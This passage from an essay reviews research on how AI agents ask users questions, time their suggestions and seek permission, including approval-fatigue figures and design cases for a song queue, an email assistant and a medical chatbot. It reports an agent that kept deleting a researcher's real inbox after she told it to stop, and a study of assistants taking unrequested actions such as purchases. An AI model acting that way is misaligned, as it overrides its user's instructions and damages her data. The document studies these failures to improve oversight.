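Zhang and colleagues also measured what agents gain by asking. Each question carried a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model judged both additional penalties. The main tests used eight models and simulated customers, most of whom revealed their preferences only when asked.

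| Limit on questions per task | Reduction in attention cost | Loss in task score | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The reductions are relative to agents with no limit. Questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of attention, so a user who would give up two points to save a unit of attention is better off with the limit, while a more patient user isn't. The quality of the questions varied more than their number. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from an average of 5.7 questions, and GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6.

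Two professional annotators also compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the judgments that weren't ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. Unnecessary questions mattered much more than long ones. But the annotators were reading transcripts. People who have to answer the questions during their own work may find them more tiring, or tiring for other reasons.

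The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a task and counted how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was unclear, the success rate was 40% without the information. Supplying it a tenth of the way through raised the rate to 78%, about as good as having it from the start. By 70% of the way through, it no longer helped. Details about which data to use helped until about halfway through. Each type of information was tested on a small set of tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

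An agent may offer help at a time that doesn't suit the user. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant offered 229 unrequested suggestions. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they had committed (saved and recorded) a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared just after they had declined an edit by the AI. They took 45 seconds on average to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for help they had requested, though the requests may have concerned harder problems.

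Designers can't always tell from activity alone when someone is ready for help. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of another programming assistant, people engaged with 53% of 398 interventions, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive. They ignored about half of the offers made at the end of a block of code, even though it looked like a natural break. The assistant also responded to comments in the code, which one participant wrote only as personal notes. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) similarly reports that writers mostly ignored an assistant's suggestions, particularly after pauses, because they wanted to keep their flow. They considered help well timed when it matched what they were trying to do at that moment.

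An agent can reduce this conflict by continuing with other work while its question waits. Suppose a user takes three hours to answer, and the agent has three hours of work that doesn't depend on her reply. It can finish in three hours if it asks first, but needs six if it does the work first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study several agents that share one person's attention. The model assigns separate penalties for notifying the person, for having them answer and for waiting, and it lets an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer itself. The paper proves that ranking questions by considering each agent separately can't always give the best order, because one agent's question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's method for coordinating the agents had an average penalty 18–31% lower than three common rules did.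 The method assumes that the system knows how likely each search for an answer is to succeed and that the person's answers are always correct.

### Approving everything

Many agents ask for permission before each action, but these prompts protect users only if they read them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

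Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with automatic checks, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Still, the figures show why a system shouldn't treat approval as strong evidence of what people want. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so even if they approved every safe one, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 1.16.

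Smaller studies suggest why people click to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners attribute repeated approvals to habit, fatigue and time pressure. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

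As they gain experience with an agent, some people may shift from approving each action to interrupting when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. According to Anthropic, users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, or the plans may have more problems.

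Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily protect them from an AI agent that does more than they asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group decided whether to approve each action, another decided only the cases that an automatic reviewer referred to them, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

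| Design | Prompts | Total time, including setup | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Automatic review | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Writing the rules may have made them less watchful, but Yan recruited some of this group later, so the groups were not fully random. Unrequested actions can also be welcome. When the assistant asked 31 people in this group about calling the airport to confirm a flight, all of them agreed.

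The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over 18 actions. Users set them up only once, so the rules could still save time over months, as the setting in the calendar example does. For that, users would need to write more "allow" and "never" rules, which they may be unwilling to do before they have seen what the assistant does.

### A song queue, an email assistant and a medical chatbot

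A song queue should mostly guess, because it makes about 15 choices an hour and the listener can easily skip a wrong one. Suppose *p* is the probability that she welcomes a song. Playing it is worth 2 if she does and −1 if she doesn't, asking first is worth 1 or −1 in the same cases, and silence is worth 0. Playing the song is then better than asking whenever *p* is above zero, and better than silence whenever *p* is above one third. The listener still needs a way to correct the queue when skips and plays don't reveal what she wants. She could choose "music for working", for example, or exclude an afternoon of children's songs from her history. The queue should also include some songs outside its estimate of her taste, because otherwise she gets no chance to show that the estimate is wrong.

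An email assistant needs different rules for different actions. It can draft a reply without asking, because nobody else sees the draft and the user can delete it. Sending is harder to undo, so the assistant should first show the user the recipient and text and ask for approval. A ten-minute delay with a cancel button would make some mistakes reversible, but only those the user notices in time. For frequent, low-risk tasks such as filing newsletters, the assistant could offer a standing rule after the user has made the same choice several times, then provide a weekly list of what the rule did. It could also hold questions that aren't urgent until the user finishes a batch of email.

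The software itself should require the user to approve a readable list of items before they are permanently deleted. An instruction in the prompt may not be enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

A medical information chatbot should rely more on asking than on inferring. The answer to a question about a painkiller may depend on whether the user is pregnant, has kidney disease or takes another medicine. The chatbot can't safely guess these facts from her writing style or from an old conversation that may have been about her mother. It should ask only for the facts that would change its answer, explain in everyday words why it needs them, and accept "I don't know". It should also let her keep information private and explain how that limits its answer.

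In a possible emergency, doing nothing is no longer worth 0. If missing an emergency is worth −1,000 and giving a needless warning is worth −10, the chatbot should warn whenever *p* is above about 1%. It should therefore tell someone with crushing chest pain to call for help before it asks about her history, and no setting for brief or reassuring answers should remove that warning. When there is time to choose between treatments, the chatbot can explain the options and their risks, but she should decide, with her doctor's advice, even if the chatbot could predict her choice.
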